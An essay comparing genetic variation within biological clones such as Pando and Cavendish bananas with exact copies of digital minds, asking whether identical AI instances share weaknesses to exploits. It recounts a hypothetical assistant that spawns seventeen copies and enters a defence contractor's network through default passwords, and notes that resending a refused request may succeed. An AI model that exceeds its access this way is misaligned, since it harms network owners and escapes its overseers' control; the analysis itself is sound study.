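# Exact Digital Copies and the Hidden Variation Within Biological Clones

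## Clones, copies and the question of shared weaknesses

A biological clone is a group of organisms that all grew asexually from one fertilised egg or seed. Biologists usually call its members genetically identical, which is close enough for most purposes. A copy of a computer file can be more exact, matching the original in every bit. If a digital mind is, or one day becomes, a file that a computer runs, its owner can start thousands of copies that are identical at the outset. Both clones and copies raise the worry, familiar to fruit growers and computer security staff, that whatever harms one may harm the rest.

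Pando, in Utah's Fishlake National Forest, looks like a forest of separate aspens but is a single quaking aspen whose many trunks share a root system. The researchers who named it Pando, Latin for "I spread", wrote in the magazine Discover that it weighs more than 13 million pounds, and nominated it as the most massive living organism in the world. Friends of Pando's *Pando By the Numbers* traces the usual figure of 47,000 trunks to a 1976 study. That study mapped the boundary from the air, counted stems in sample plots and multiplied about 440 stems per acre by 106.8 acres. Between 2006 and 2008, researchers collected tissue from across the grove, and their tests assigned it all to one tree. Friends of Pando describes the samples as "all genetically identical", which slightly overstates their similarity, because the trunks carry mutations that arose as the clone grew.

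In April 2024 some users complained that Claude 3, a language model made by Anthropic, had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a comment that the software developer Simon Willison (2024) reproduced, that the model is stored in a static file and that tens of thousands of identical servers load it each time from "a frozen pristine copy", so it could not drift. The hardware has not always been so uniform. InfoQ (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, under "strict equivalence standards", and also reports a compiler bug on the Google chips that affected requests to one model for almost two weeks. Two servers can therefore hold the same model and still compute slightly different things with it. Unlike two Pando trunks, though, they share a single unchanging master copy.

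### Genets and ramets

For Pando, "tree" could mean one trunk or all 47,000, so botanists speak of genets and ramets instead. A genet is everything that has grown asexually from one fertilised egg or seed, so the whole of Pando is one genet. A ramet is one physically distinct unit of a genet, such as a single Pando stem.

Yu, Renton and colleagues (2024), in *A somatic genetic clock for clonal species*, describe how body cells descended from a genet's fertilised egg multiply and form new ramets by branching or budding. After a few years, a ramet often separates from the parent tissue and lives independently. Plants, animals, seaweeds and fungi all include species that grow like this. The oldest genet in the eelgrass meadows that Yu and colleagues studied was about 1,400 years old. In aspen, new stems grow as suckers from roots that spread sideways. According to Ally, Ritland and Otto (2010),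 in *Aging in a Long-Lived Clonal Tree*, an aspen stem can reproduce this way at one year old but takes 10 to 20 years to reach sexual maturity.

Ally and colleagues also treat a clone as a population of ramets. This is useful for thinking about disease, because a fungus spreads from stem to stem, and how far it gets depends partly on how closely the stems resemble each other.

An organism's genotype is its genetic makeup, the sequence of its DNA. Its phenotype is the set of features it has, such as its height, the chemistry of its leaves and whether a given fungus can infect it. Organisms with the same genotype can have different phenotypes, and Botany One, a plant-science site, attributes the variety among trees of one species to differences in gene activity, surroundings and development. Knowing that the members of a clone are genetically identical is therefore not enough to tell whether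 a disease can spread through it, because that depends on their phenotypes.

### Templates and instances

A mind template is the stored file used to start copies of a digital mind. Only one of the two kinds of digital mind relevant here exists.

The existing kind of digital mind is the language model, a program that produces text by choosing one word (or piece of a word) after another. Its template is a file of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that largely determine how the model responds to a given text. We can call it a mind without deciding whether it has experiences. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, speaks more cautiously of "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and having quasi-beliefs is enough to make a model open to deception.

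The hypothetical kind is the brain emulation. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe scanning a particular brain in detail, then building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. The template would be the saved state of that model. They point out that this would allow back-up copies of a person. Such a back-up would hold a finished mind, whereas a seed holds something closer to instructions for growing one.

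An instance is one running copy of a mind template, with its own inputs and memory. Each instance is defined by its history rather than by the server it runs on. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that a single conversation with a language model can move between many chips in different parts of the world. One server can also handle many conversations.

Two templates are bitwise-identical if they are the same in every stored bit. The word applies equally to two instances at the moment they start, but it promises nothing about an hour later. Sandberg and Bostrom have a notation, devised to say when one system emulates another, that makes this easy to see. A system in state x(t) receives inputs I and moves to its next state by a rule f, while a second rule g turns its state into outward behaviour:

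x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

Two instances of one template share f, g and the starting state x(0), but their inputs I may differ. Different inputs can lead to different states, and the instances may then respond differently even to the same question. Sandberg and Bostrom add that noise or chaos (tiny differences that grow) may make emulations diverge, with each still behaving as the original plausibly might have.

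The features that all copies of a language model share are fairly easy to distinguish from those that can vary. Arbel and colleagues write that an AI agent's goals depend on several stages of training, the standing instructions that a business gives it, the user's requests, and accumulated memories. Training shapes the weights, which are the same in every copy. The other influences can vary between instances.

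Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what counts as an individual AI. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection. Three months later, the FBI comes to ask about unauthorised use of a defence contractor's network. The assistant and its copies could count as one agent, because they all began identical, or as eighteen, because each had its own tasks and memory. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports six coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI self, including around the weights, the instance, the character or the whole lineage of models. Chalmers favours a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) examines a view that groups together all the instances of a model that show the same persona. The main objection it gives is that nothing psychological connects these instances,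 so two running at once can hold contradictory beliefs.

The study of shared weaknesses does not need to settle this dispute. A misleading message reaches one running copy, with whatever that copy has in its memory, and either deceives it or does not. The instance is therefore the unit to count, much as the ramet is for a fungus. Contradictory beliefs in two instances complicate a theory of personal identity, but they may help protect the instances' owner, because a lie that fits one instance's beliefs may conflict with the other's.

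### What counts as an exploit

An exploit is an input or action that makes a target behave as an attacker wants, against the wishes of the target or its owner. The word comes from computer security and fits programs best. For example, suppose a program sets aside room for a name of 50 letters but never checks the length. An attacker who enters a much longer "name", with commands hidden in the excess, may get the program to run them. A cruder exploit is to enter a device's default credentials, the user name and password set at the factory. The assistants in Arbel and colleagues' story get onto other people's networks partly this way. A default password opens every device of that model whose owner never changed it.

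For a plant, the exploit is a pathogen that gets past its defences, such as a fungus whose spores can enter the leaf and feed there without triggering the plant's resistance. A fungus has no aim, so the definition needs a slight change. The equivalent of the attacker's aim is that the infected tissue supports the fungus's growth at the expense of the plant's.

For a mind, an exploit is an input that reliably misleads it, as a confidence trick does to a person. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, describes several attempts to mislead them. People may pose as Anthropic to manipulate the model, or claim to be a doctor or a security tester to obtain something it would otherwise refuse. Someone may also stage a deception to provoke it into a harmful intervention, which can be hard to detect from within a single conversation. The same passage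 warns that the model's errors can be "duplicated across conversations". Elsewhere Anthropic recommends that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, because its choice of reply is more like a policy than a single decision. An attacker can likewise send one message to 1,000 instances.

A digital mind can be attacked both as a mind and as a program, so even one that could not be fooled might be compromised through the computer it runs on. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that the safety of brain emulation depends partly on computer security. In their view, developing the technology openly appears to make it safer if people can keep the computers that run emulations secure, but may be more dangerous if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable.

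A population is uniformly exploitable if an exploit that works on one member works on nearly all of them. Such a population can still be hard to exploit. For example, a thousand copies of a very wary mind might resist every trick but one, which would work on all of them. In a crowd of a thousand strangers, any given swindle will fool many people, but many others will walk away from it.

### Differences that last and differences that do not

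When an exploit works on some members of a population and fails on others, it matters a great deal why.

A persistent difference stays with an individual or instance from one attempt on it to the next. In a block of flats where each front door has its own lock, a burglar with a stolen key can open one door, and if the key fails at number 12 today, it will fail there tomorrow. A transient difference is set anew by chance on each attempt. If a shop's guard looks away at random moments, a thief who is spotted on the way in on Monday may get past on Tuesday.

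Persistent and transient differences between members can look the same after a single attempt. If an exploit succeeds against 500 members out of 1,000 and the difference is persistent, the other 500 are safe from that exploit however often the attacker repeats it. If the difference is transient, and all members are equally vulnerable with a 50% chance of being compromised each time, a second attempt compromises about 250 of the survivors, a third about 125, and after ten attempts roughly one of the original thousand is left.

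Living things and digital minds both have some differences that last and others that are due to chance. One aspen stem may have tougher leaves than its neighbour all summer, but whether a leaf was wet on the night the spores landed is luck. Many language models pick each next word partly at random, so a request that one instance refuses may succeed when the attacker sends it again. The standing instructions that a business gives its own instances, however, stay in place between attempts. The memory of a conversation falls in between, because it persists within that conversation but an attacker who can open a new one leaves it behind.

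### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that exact copies are worse off than clones runs as follows.

1. Clones contain hidden variation. Their members differ through new mutations, through chemical marks on DNA that alter gene activity, and through chance events in development, even though people call them identical.
2. That variation makes some members harder to exploit than others.
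3. Exact copies of a digital mind lack it.
4. Nothing else replaces it.

Therefore exact copies are more uniformly exploitable than any clone.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. Pando's stems might differ at thousands of places in their DNA without any of those differences affecting how a fungus gets in. The first premise would then be true and the second false, and the clone would in practice be as uniform a target as a set of perfect copies. The third premise, which concerns storage and copying, would fail if errors crept into the files unnoticed. The fourth is the hardest to defend because it rules out every possible substitute, whether different memories, different instructions, or variation that an owner adds on purpose. One good substitute would make it false, but the difference would have to be more than transient, since a purely transient one only makes the attacker try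 again.

The conclusion that exact copies are more uniformly exploitable than "any" biological clone is also more ambitious than it may look. It applies to an old genet spread over a hundred acres, which is the easy comparison, but also to a handful of young cuttings from one parent, raised side by side in the same greenhouse, which would have had far less time and occasion to become different.

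## How mutations make the members of a clone differ

Every time a plant cell divides, it copies its DNA, and the copy sometimes contains a mistake. Chemicals and ultraviolet light also damage DNA between divisions, and cells occasionally repair the damage wrongly. Either kind of change is called a somatic mutation if it arises in body cells during growth instead of coming from a parent. Plants produce a great many somatic mutations, but many stay in the patch of bark or single leaf where they began. A mutation makes one stem of a clone differ from the next only if it gets into the cells from which a new stem grows.

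### From one cell to a new stem

Shoots grow from their tips, and each tip contains a small cluster of stem cells called the meristem. Iwasa, Tomimoto and Satake (2024), in *Genetic diversity within a tree and alternative indexes for different evolutionary effects*, describe how these cells usually divide. One of the two new cells stays in the tip as a stem cell, and the other leaves to become part of the shoot. The departing cell divides a limited number of times, its descendants swell, and this new tissue pushes the tip up.

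If one stem cell miscopies a single letter of its DNA, putting a T where there should be a C, its successor inherits the T, and so does every cell the two contribute to the shoot. *Spatial variation in the mutation rate within the plant shoot apical meristem* (Amundson, Marimuthu and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of founding stem cells at two to four in each layer of the tip. If there are three, the mutation occupies a wedge that extends about a third of the way round the stem.

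The wedge can grow or vanish. Cell walls hold plant cells in place, but a stem cell sometimes fails to leave a successor, and then a neighbour divides to fill the gap. The mutation disappears from the tip if the mutant cell is the one that leaves no successor, but it may spread if the cell next to it leaves none.

Branching speeds this up. In many trees, according to Iwasa and colleagues, only a small fraction of the tip's stem cells contribute to a side bud. A bud that forms inside the mutant wedge can therefore have only mutant cells in the affected layer, and the whole branch that grows from it will then have the T. A cutting from that branch grows into a plant with the mutation on every side. This seems to have happened to an apricot tree in Spain that Goel, Campoy and colleagues (2024) examined in *The vast majority of somatic mutations in plants are layer-specific*. They found 21 mutations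 in the fruit skins of all seven branches they sampled, and concluded that the cutting the tree grew from probably already had them.

An aspen spreads without a grower by sending up new stems from its roots. A mutation that spreads through a branch high in the crown will probably die with that stem. One that arises in a growing root is more likely to persist, because a sucker that sprouts from the mutant part of the root carries it from the start. The new ramet then has a lasting difference from its neighbours, which it can pass on to its own suckers.

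### Why a plant is a mosaic

Even the cells of a single stem do not all have the same DNA. Biologists call an organism with this kind of variation a mosaic. In long-lived plants, DNA differs both between branches and between layers of cells.

In most flowering plants, the stem cells of a shoot tip lie in three layers. The outer layer forms the skin of the leaves and fruit, the middle layer forms the eggs, the pollen and most of the flesh, and the inner layer forms the veins and core. Cells usually divide within their own layer, so a mutation tends to stay in the layer where it arose. When Goel and colleagues sequenced the peel and flesh of their apricots separately, 193 of the 205 mutations they found were in only one of the two. As a result, the peels of two apricots from opposite sides of the tree were more alike than the peel and flesh of a single apricot.

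The layers also affect which mutations a clone can pass on. Amundson and colleagues note that in a potato plant grown from a piece of stem, the roots come entirely from the innermost layer. If aspen roots form the same way, a mutation in a stem's skin cannot reach the roots or the suckers that grow from them.

Mutations that arise in leaves are lost for a different reason. Beaulieu, Avila de Dios and Seymour (2026), in *Somatic selection shapes mutation accumulation in Citrus sinensis*, studied a 149-year-old navel orange tree in Riverside, California. They took two neighbouring leaves from each of 14 places in the canopy and found 12,025 somatic mutations. Of these, 4,794 each appeared in only one leaf. They had arisen after the leaf began to form, in cells that would never produce a bud, so they would be lost when the leaf fell. Another 3,660 appeared in both leaves of at least one pair,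 so they must have come from a growing tip. The ends of the branches had nearly twice as many of these as the bases, as expected if mutations build up while a branch grows.

Earlier surveys of sweet orange had reported only 25 to 32 somatic mutations. Beaulieu and colleagues found about four hundred times as many because they had a better reference genome and sequenced more deeply. Sequencing machines read DNA in short fragments, and the depth is the number of fragments that cover a given position. Half of the mutations in the Riverside tree appeared in 15% of the fragments or fewer. At low depth, such a mutation is easy to miss or to confuse with a sequencing error.

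### Counting mutations in Pando

Pineau, Mock and colleagues (2026) report the largest search for mutations within Pando in *Mosaic of somatic mutations in one of Earth's largest organisms, Pando*. The main dispute about the search is over its sequencing depth. The team used leaves from a 50-metre grid across the grove and its surroundings, and 89 of the 184 samples belonged to Pando. Sequencing hundreds of complete genomes would have cost too much, so they sequenced only scattered parts of each one.

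They then had to tell new mutations from variants that were already in the seed. Nobody has the original seedling for comparison, so they discarded any variant that also occurred in neighbouring clones or in 100 aspens from elsewhere in the region. They also dropped variants found in only one sample, which might be misreadings, and variants found in more than 80% of samples, which were probably already in the seed. That left 3,942 "putative" somatic mutations.

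To check the reliability of their list of mutations, Pineau and colleagues sequenced 12 samples eight times each. The mutations confirmed by repeated sequencing appeared only about 20% of the time when the same samples were sequenced once. The researchers considered two extreme possibilities: either they were missing about 80% of the real mutations, or only 20% of those on their list were real.

The researchers expected neighbouring stems to share more mutations than distant ones, since a root from one tree reaches only about 15 metres. The effect was tiny across the whole grove. Samples that shared a mutation were on average 264 metres apart, compared with 280 metres when they shuffled the locations at random. The pattern was clearer among stems a few metres apart, especially in leaves, where the correlation between distance and shared mutations was −0.44, compared with −0.02 for the whole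 grove.

Pineau and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak pattern. Roots that advance 15 metres per generation of stems could cross the grove in about 133 generations, so thousands of years of growth may have mixed Pando thoroughly. Alternatively, most mutations may stay in local tissue and never reach a new stem. The journal eLife published the paper with its reviews, and one reviewer suspects that many of the apparent mutations are errors, which would be scattered regardless of distance.

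The reviewers' case rests largely on the depth, which averaged about 13 fragments per position and was as low as four at some positions. Pando is triploid, so it has three copies of each chromosome, while most plants and animals have two. A new mutation normally alters only one copy, so even if every cell in a leaf had it, only four or five of 13 fragments would show it. A mutation restricted to the skin would be much harder to see. Beaulieu and colleagues cite a figure of 9% for the share of leaf cells that are skin cells in one fruit tree. At that share, an average of 0.4 of the 13 fragments would show the mutation. The machine also misreads about three letters in every thousand.

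One reviewer thought that no reanalysis could rescue the data. eLife was milder in its assessment of the Pando paper, describing the study as "useful" but the evidence for several of its main conclusions as "incomplete". The clustering among nearby leaves suggests that some of the mutations are real, because random misreadings would not cluster. It doesn't show how many are real, so the figure of 3,942 is best treated as provisional.

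The estimates of Pando's age have the same weakness. Pineau and colleagues arranged the samples in a family tree according to their mutations, then used a yearly mutation rate to convert the tree's height into time. This gave a range of roughly 12,000 to 37,000 years. An earlier version, *Mosaic of Somatic Mutations in Earth's Oldest Living Organism, Pando* (Pineau, Mock and colleagues, 2024), gave about 16,000 to 80,000 years. Much of the drop in the upper limit comes from the repeat test. In 2024 they analysed the repeated and single readings separately and recovered only six of 101 mutations, which implied that they were missing 94% of the real ones and that Pando could be very old. Analysing the two sets together raised the recovery to 20% and lowered the maximum age.

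Mud from Fish Lake, near Pando, holds a continuous 15,000-year record of aspen-type pollen. A clone that old is therefore plausible, but the pollen could have come from other aspens. The yearly mutation rate used to estimate Pando's age comes from another species, so if aspens mutate faster, Pando is younger than estimated.

### How many differences to expect between two stems

That borrowed rate comes from a black cottonwood, a relative of the aspen, near Mount Hood in Oregon. In *A genome assembly and the somatic genetic and epigenetic mutation rate*, Hofmeister, Denkena and colleagues (2020) studied two large stems that had sprouted from the stump of a tree that came down more than 300 years ago. They dated the branches from thin cores of wood, sequenced leaves from eight of them, and calculated how quickly differences accumulated after the branches separated. The rate was 1.33 × 10⁻¹⁰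 mutations per base (one letter of DNA) per haploid genome (one full set of chromosomes) per year. Chemical marks on the tree's DNA changed thousands of times as often.

So small a number is hard to picture, but it is enough to estimate how much two Pando stems should differ. Suppose that their lineages split 10,000 years ago. Each has been gaining mutations of its own since then, so the expected number of differences is

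D = 2 × t × c × L × µ

where t is the time since the split, c the number of copies of the genome in each cell, L the length of one copy in bases and µ the yearly rate. The 2 is there because there are two lineages. Pineau and colleagues give a genome length of 480 million bases for the aspen, and Pando has three copies, so

D = 2 × 10,000 × 3 × 480,000,000 × 1.33 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 3,800.

The two stems would differ at about 3,800 places out of 1.44 billion, or one in every 380,000. Two copies of a long novel that differed at this rate might match letter for letter for hundreds of pages.

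The estimate depends far more on the mutation rate than on the genome length. Bae, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Chromosome-level genome assembly of the Asian aspen Populus davidiana Dode*, measured 408 million bases in a related species, and using that length would lower the estimate to about 3,300. Hofmeister and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for the rate of 1.53 × 10⁻¹¹ to 4.18 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the number of differences could be anything from about 440 to 12,000.

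Other plants may fall well outside that range. Amundson and colleagues found that in the inner layers of the potato variety Desiree, the DNA between genes gained about 2 × 10⁻⁸ mutations per base per year. Potatoes have four copies of each chromosome, so the rate per copy is a quarter of that, which is still nearly 40 times the cottonwood's rate. The skin layer mutated even faster. Amundson and colleagues warn against reading too much into rates per year, and a potato that growers replant every season lives very differently from a tree.

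The same formula works for young clones. At the cottonwood's rate, a triploid aspen lineage picks up roughly one mutation every five years. Two cuttings taken from the same shoot five years ago should differ at about two places, plus any differences already present between the buds they grew from.

### Bananas, oranges and walnuts

Many crops are clones, including the Cavendish banana, which growers multiply without seed and which makes up about 95% of the bananas in world trade. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Somatic mutations trace the global spread and microevolution of Cavendish bananas*, sequenced 144 Cavendish plants from 21 countries, including some from Chatsworth House in England, whose owners have maintained the plant for about 200 years. They used mutations that some plants shared and others lacked to work out how the plants were related, much as scholars use copying errors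 to group medieval manuscripts. They traced the plants to a common ancestor that probably lived in Asia around the 10th century.

Kim and colleagues list 963,253 variants that have probably built up in the Cavendish lineage since it separated from that of Gros Michel, the banana that dominated exports before Cavendish. They included only variants present in all 144 Cavendish plants and absent from Gros Michel, so none of them distinguishes those plants from one another. If one of these variants made the plants susceptible to a fungus, every Cavendish plantation would be susceptible.

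Only mutations since their common ancestor can make one Cavendish plant different from another. Two plants whose lineages parted a thousand years ago would differ at about 380 places if bananas had a genome as long as the aspen's and mutated at the cottonwood's rate. At 40 times that rate, which is close to the rate in the potato's inner layers, they would differ at about 15,000 places. Neither rate comes from bananas, but both totals are far below 963,253.

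Some of these differences matter to growers. Kim and colleagues found signs of strong selection for an altered form of SLR1, a protein that restrains a growth hormone and helps control stem height. ProMusa's *The hidden side of banana diversity* describes how growers have selected plants with useful mutations, which has produced several varieties of Cavendish that shoppers can hardly tell apart.

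Besides studying the old tree in Riverside, Beaulieu and colleagues compared 199 sweet orange trees from the same clonal lineage and found 28,007 single-letter variants among them. When they examined six of the lineage's varieties with longer reads and more sensitive settings, they found 25,043, almost as many as in the 199 trees. Because totals depend so much on the method, it is risky to rank species by totals from different studies.

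The method of cloning can matter more than the clone's age. Davis, Leslie and colleagues (2026), in *Genome degradation in plant tissue culture*, studied Chandler, the world's most popular walnut variety. Researchers at the University of California, Davis have kept it as trees in a field, as shoots in laboratory vessels (the oldest since 1985), and as somatic embryos, which are tiny plants that develop from body cells without fertilisation. The embryos all descend from a single one that researchers produced in 1995 and have multiplied ever since by letting new embryos bud from existing ones.

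The embryos had more than 36 times as many mutations as the trees. The 1985 shoots had over 11 times as many as the trees, and newer shoot cultures had fewer, in proportion to their shorter time in the laboratory. The embryos also had larger genetic changes that the shoots and trees did not. Every embryo had an extra copy of one chromosome, and all but two had an extra copy of another. In the embryo that Davis and colleagues examined most closely, stretches of DNA that can copy themselves around the genome had made 166 new insertions. Changes to whole chromosomes altered the activity of thousands of genes.

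The way embryos form partly explains this. Each new walnut embryo seems to grow from one cell in the skin of an older one, so any mutation in that cell ends up in every cell of the new plant. Over thirty years of this, mutations accumulate without the slow competition between neighbouring cells that occurs in a shoot tip. In the trees and shoots, Davis and colleagues found almost no mutations that were present in every cell, since those plants remained mosaics. They could not tell whether the embryo cells also acquired more mutations per division or just divided more often.

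These embryos are an extreme case because they all came from one founder and most had spent decades in culture. Davis and colleagues expect far less damage in plants that spend only a short time in culture. They found that the walnut changed more over thirty years in a laboratory than over a similar period in an orchard, so a clone's age alone is not enough to judge its uniformity.

### Why most mutations change no trait

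Many mutations have no effect on a plant because much of its DNA does not code for proteins. In the cottonwood, 46% of the mutations fell in transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can move or copy themselves within the genome. Fewer fell in genes than expected by chance. In the Riverside orange tree, the mutations were concentrated in repetitive DNA near the ends of chromosomes, where there are few working genes.

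Genes also seem to be partly protected from mutation. In both potato varieties that Amundson and colleagues studied, the DNA between genes gained mutations at two to four times the rate of the genes. Cells may repair genes more reliably than other DNA, and cells with a badly damaged gene may be outcompeted by their neighbours. Beaulieu and colleagues found evidence of this competition. Mutations that cut a protein short were rarer than expected among mutations that had passed through a growing tip, but not among mutations in a single leaf, where neighbouring cells have less time to outcompete a damaged one.

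Even a mutation in a gene may have no effect. The genetic code has several sequences for most of the building blocks of proteins, so some mutations leave the protein unchanged. If the protein does change, the plant usually has at least one other, undamaged copy of the gene, and Pando has two. A mutation in one layer also affects only the parts that grow from that layer. Goel and colleagues confirmed this in apricot leaves, where cells used the altered version of a gene only if they came from the layer with the mutation.

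Beaulieu and colleagues found 19,085 mutations in the 199 orange trees, leaving aside the repetitive chromosome ends. Of these, 1,537 swapped one building block of a protein for another, and 99 cut a protein short. If Pando's mutations are distributed in the same way, the 3,800 differences between two stems would include about 300 swaps, many of them harmless, and about 20 shortened proteins. The estimate of serious mutations from potatoes is similar. Only eight of the 1,777 mutations in Desiree's skin layer looked likely to disrupt a gene seriously, which would correspond to about 17 out of 3,800.

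Even a few mutations can be important. Hofmeister and colleagues mention the nectarine, which arose from a somatic mutation in a peach and lacks the peach's fuzz. In the old orange tree, protein-changing mutations were unusually common in several groups of genes, including some involved in defence against disease, although Beaulieu and colleagues consider this finding preliminary. The mutations affect a pathogen only if its attack depends on one of the 20 or so broken genes or the 300 altered ones.

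## Differences that arise without mutation

Two cuttings taken from the same aspen five years ago might differ by only a couple of mutations. They can still grow into noticeably different trees, because cells gain and lose chemical marks on their DNA and because chance affects how every organism develops. In people and other vertebrates, variation also arises as certain immune cells develop, when each cell cuts up some of its own genes and rejoins the pieces in a new combination. This changes the cell's DNA, but it is a normal part of development, not a copying mistake.

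### How cells copy chemical marks

An epigenetic difference is a difference in the chemical marks or packaging of DNA that affects gene activity without changing the sequence. The best-known mark is the methyl group, a small cluster of atoms that a cell can attach to the letter C. Plants use methyl groups to keep some stretches of DNA switched off, especially transposable elements, which might otherwise copy themselves around the genome.

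A dividing cell has to copy the marks on its DNA as well as the sequence. C on one strand pairs with G on the other, so where one strand reads CG, the other strand, read in the opposite direction, also reads CG. Both strands therefore have a C that can hold a mark. Before dividing, the cell separates the strands and builds a new partner for each. The old strands keep their marks, but the new ones start without any. An enzyme then adds the missing mark wherever only one strand has one.

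If the enzyme misses a site, the old strand still has its mark, so little changes at first. At the next division, one daughter cell gets the marked strand and the other gets the bare one. In the second daughter, the new strand is also bare because the enzyme has no mark to copy. All of that cell's descendants will lack the mark unless something restores it. Biologists call such a change an epimutation. Cells also mark bare sites by mistake.

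Epimutations could arise during ordinary growth or during the formation of eggs and pollen. *AlphaBeta*, a companion paper to the study of the old cottonwood in Oregon, notes that a tree can help separate these possibilities because its branches grow for centuries without sex. Hofmeister and colleagues found that the cottonwood's branches differed more in their marks the longer ago they had separated. The fastest-changing parts of the genome were also the same as in thale cress, a small weed that researchers had bred from seed for more than 60 generations. They concluded that most epimutations come from copying errors in ordinary cell division.

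### Epimutation in a 330-year-old tree

In the cottonwood, a CG site lost its methyl mark at a rate of 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ per year and gained one at a rate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ per year. A DNA letter mutated at a rate of 1.33 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year, so a mark was about 44,000 times more likely to disappear in a given year than a letter was to change. At these rates, a mark would last about 170,000 years on average, and a letter about 7.5 billion years.

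If Pando's marks change at the cottonwood's rate, two stems whose lineages split 10,000 years ago would each have lost about 6% of their original marks, ignoring any they regained. They would differ at roughly one in ten of the originally marked sites, compared with one in 380,000 letters of DNA.

Most of these changes seem to have no effect. Hofmeister and colleagues found 2,937 genes whose activity differed between branches, about a tenth of the genes in use. These differences did not reliably increase with the time since two branches had separated, and they did not follow the differences in methylation. The researchers think that gene activity depends more on a branch's current surroundings. They found a few exceptions, including a gene that was less active in the branches with more methylation beside it.

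Some epimutations last much longer than others. Hofmeister and colleagues followed 4,488 stretches of DNA where many marks had changed together, through eight branches. A typical stretch changed state in about three of the seven steps from one branch to the next, and a few changed at every step. In others, every branch on one stem had the marks and every branch on the other lacked them, so the change probably happened soon after the stems separated and then lasted for centuries. Even an unstable mark is likely to outlast a single infection, so it counts as a persistent difference.

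A sucker starts with the marks of the root cells it grows from. Seeds can inherit marks too. Hofmeister and colleagues cite work on thale cress in which between 91% and 99.998% of methylated regions passed unchanged down the generations. They also cite a tomato whose fruit does not ripen because of an epimutation that reverts at a rate of only about one in 1,000 per generation.

Surroundings can also alter epigenetic marks. *Environmental Adaptation of Genetically Uniform Organisms with the Help of Epigenetic Mechanisms* describes a North American fish that reproduces clonally. Fish of one lineage had similar methylation within a lake but clearly different methylation between lakes. Such marks would help distinguish trees at opposite ends of a large grove, but would do little to distinguish cuttings on the same greenhouse bench.

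### The oil palm's mantled fruit

A change in marks in the wrong place can cause serious defects, as in some cloned oil palms. Growers multiply their best palms by raising plantlets from small pieces of tissue in the laboratory. Some of these later bear "mantled" fruit, which *Protein Profiling and Histone Deacetylation Activities in Somaclonal Variants of Oil Palm* describes as finger-like, with a thick outer coat and much less oil. About 5% of palms from tissue culture are abnormal.

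Mantled palms have fewer methyl marks than normal ones across the genome, which made it hard to identify the loss responsible for their abnormal flowers. These flowers resemble those of plants with a fault in a particular family of flower genes. In *DNA Methylation and Expression of the EgDEF1 Gene and Neighboring Retrotransposons*, Jaligot, Hooi and colleagues (2014) examined the oil palm's version of one such gene and found that it had almost no methylation to lose. According to *Unveiling the Secrets of Oil Palm Genetics*, Meilina Ong-Abdullah's team compared methylation across the genome and traced the abnormality to a transposable element called Karma. Karma's methylation changes during tissue culture, and the plant also loses certain small RNA molecules.

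There is strong evidence that this is not an ordinary mutation. *Tissue Culture of Oil Palm* notes that researchers looked for differences in DNA sequence between mantled and normal palms and found none. A mantled palm can differ from its healthy clone-mates for life, but some recover partly or completely after a time in the field, which would be very odd if they had a broken gene. The fault can also pass to offspring, but not in the proportions that ordinary genes produce.

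### Chance during growth

Developmental noise consists of chance events during growth that make organisms with the same genes and environment turn out differently. Much of it begins inside single cells. A cell usually has only two copies of a gene and may have just a few molecules of the protein that switches it on. Those molecules drift until they bump into the right piece of DNA, so two identical neighboring cells can make quite different amounts of a protein in the same hour.

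Small chance differences between cells usually average out, but a growing tissue can make them permanent. Often two neighbouring cells each send a signal that makes the other less likely to take on a certain role. If one cell happens to produce slightly more of the signal, the other produces less, which allows the first to produce still more. The first cell soon takes on the role permanently, although either cell could have done so.

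The marbled crayfish is a clear example. All marbled crayfish are female, and their eggs develop without fertilisation. *The methylome of the marbled crayfish links gene body methylation* cites whole-genome sequencing that found so little variation that the world population counts as one clone. An artery that runs down from the crayfish's heart usually passes to one side of the body's midline. In *Symmetry variation in the heart-descending artery system of the parthenogenetic marbled crayfish*, Vogt, Wirkner and Richter (2009) examined thin sections of 133 juveniles and found that the artery was almost equally likely to pass on either side: it went left in 50.4% of them and right in 45.1%, and was symmetrical in the other 4.5%.

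Other traits of the crayfish vary by degree. *Production of different phenotypes from the same genotype* describes sisters raised from the same batches of eggs on one kind of food, with more of it than they could eat. At 164 days old, the heaviest crayfish in one group that shared an aquarium weighed about 20 times as much as the lightest. In a group of eight sisters, the five that died naturally lived 437 to 910 days. Sisters kept alone also grew at different speeds, so fighting over food cannot fully explain the differences. The researchers suspect that small early differences in appetite or metabolism reinforce themselves. When they put five sisters of equal size in a tank without shelter, one came to dominate the others and grew much faster, although all had plenty to eat.

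Some traits varied far less. In 182 juveniles, shell length and the numbers of smell and taste organs differed by only about 5% within a batch of the same age. Colour, however, varied greatly. Each of the several hundred crayfish examined had its own marbling pattern, which stayed recognisable as the animal grew and did not resemble its mother's.

### Dividing up a trait's variance

To compare these sources of difference, biologists use the variance of a trait, the average squared distance of individuals from the mean. In the simplest version, the total variance V has three parts:

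V = V_G + V_E + V_R

V_G comes from differences in genes and V_E from differences in surroundings. V_R, the residual, is the variation that neither explains. The formula leaves out cases where a gene has an effect only in certain surroundings.

If body length in a wild population had a variance of 100, with 40 from genes, 30 from surroundings and 30 from neither, a clone living in the same range of ponds would have a variance of about 60. Its genetic variance, V_G, would be almost zero because only somatic mutations would contribute to it. Moving the clone into identical tanks would reduce the total variance to about 30, and further inbreeding would not lower it. *Production of different phenotypes from the same genotype* cites work on animals from water fleas to armadillos in which developmental variation often accounted for more than half of a trait's total variation.

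The residual itself has two components if the trait can change from day to day, as behaviour does:

V_R = V_I + V_W

V_I measures lasting differences between individuals, while V_W measures how much each individual varies around its own average. Researchers can separate them only by testing the same individuals several times. The share that lasts is the repeatability:

R = V_I / (V_I + V_W)

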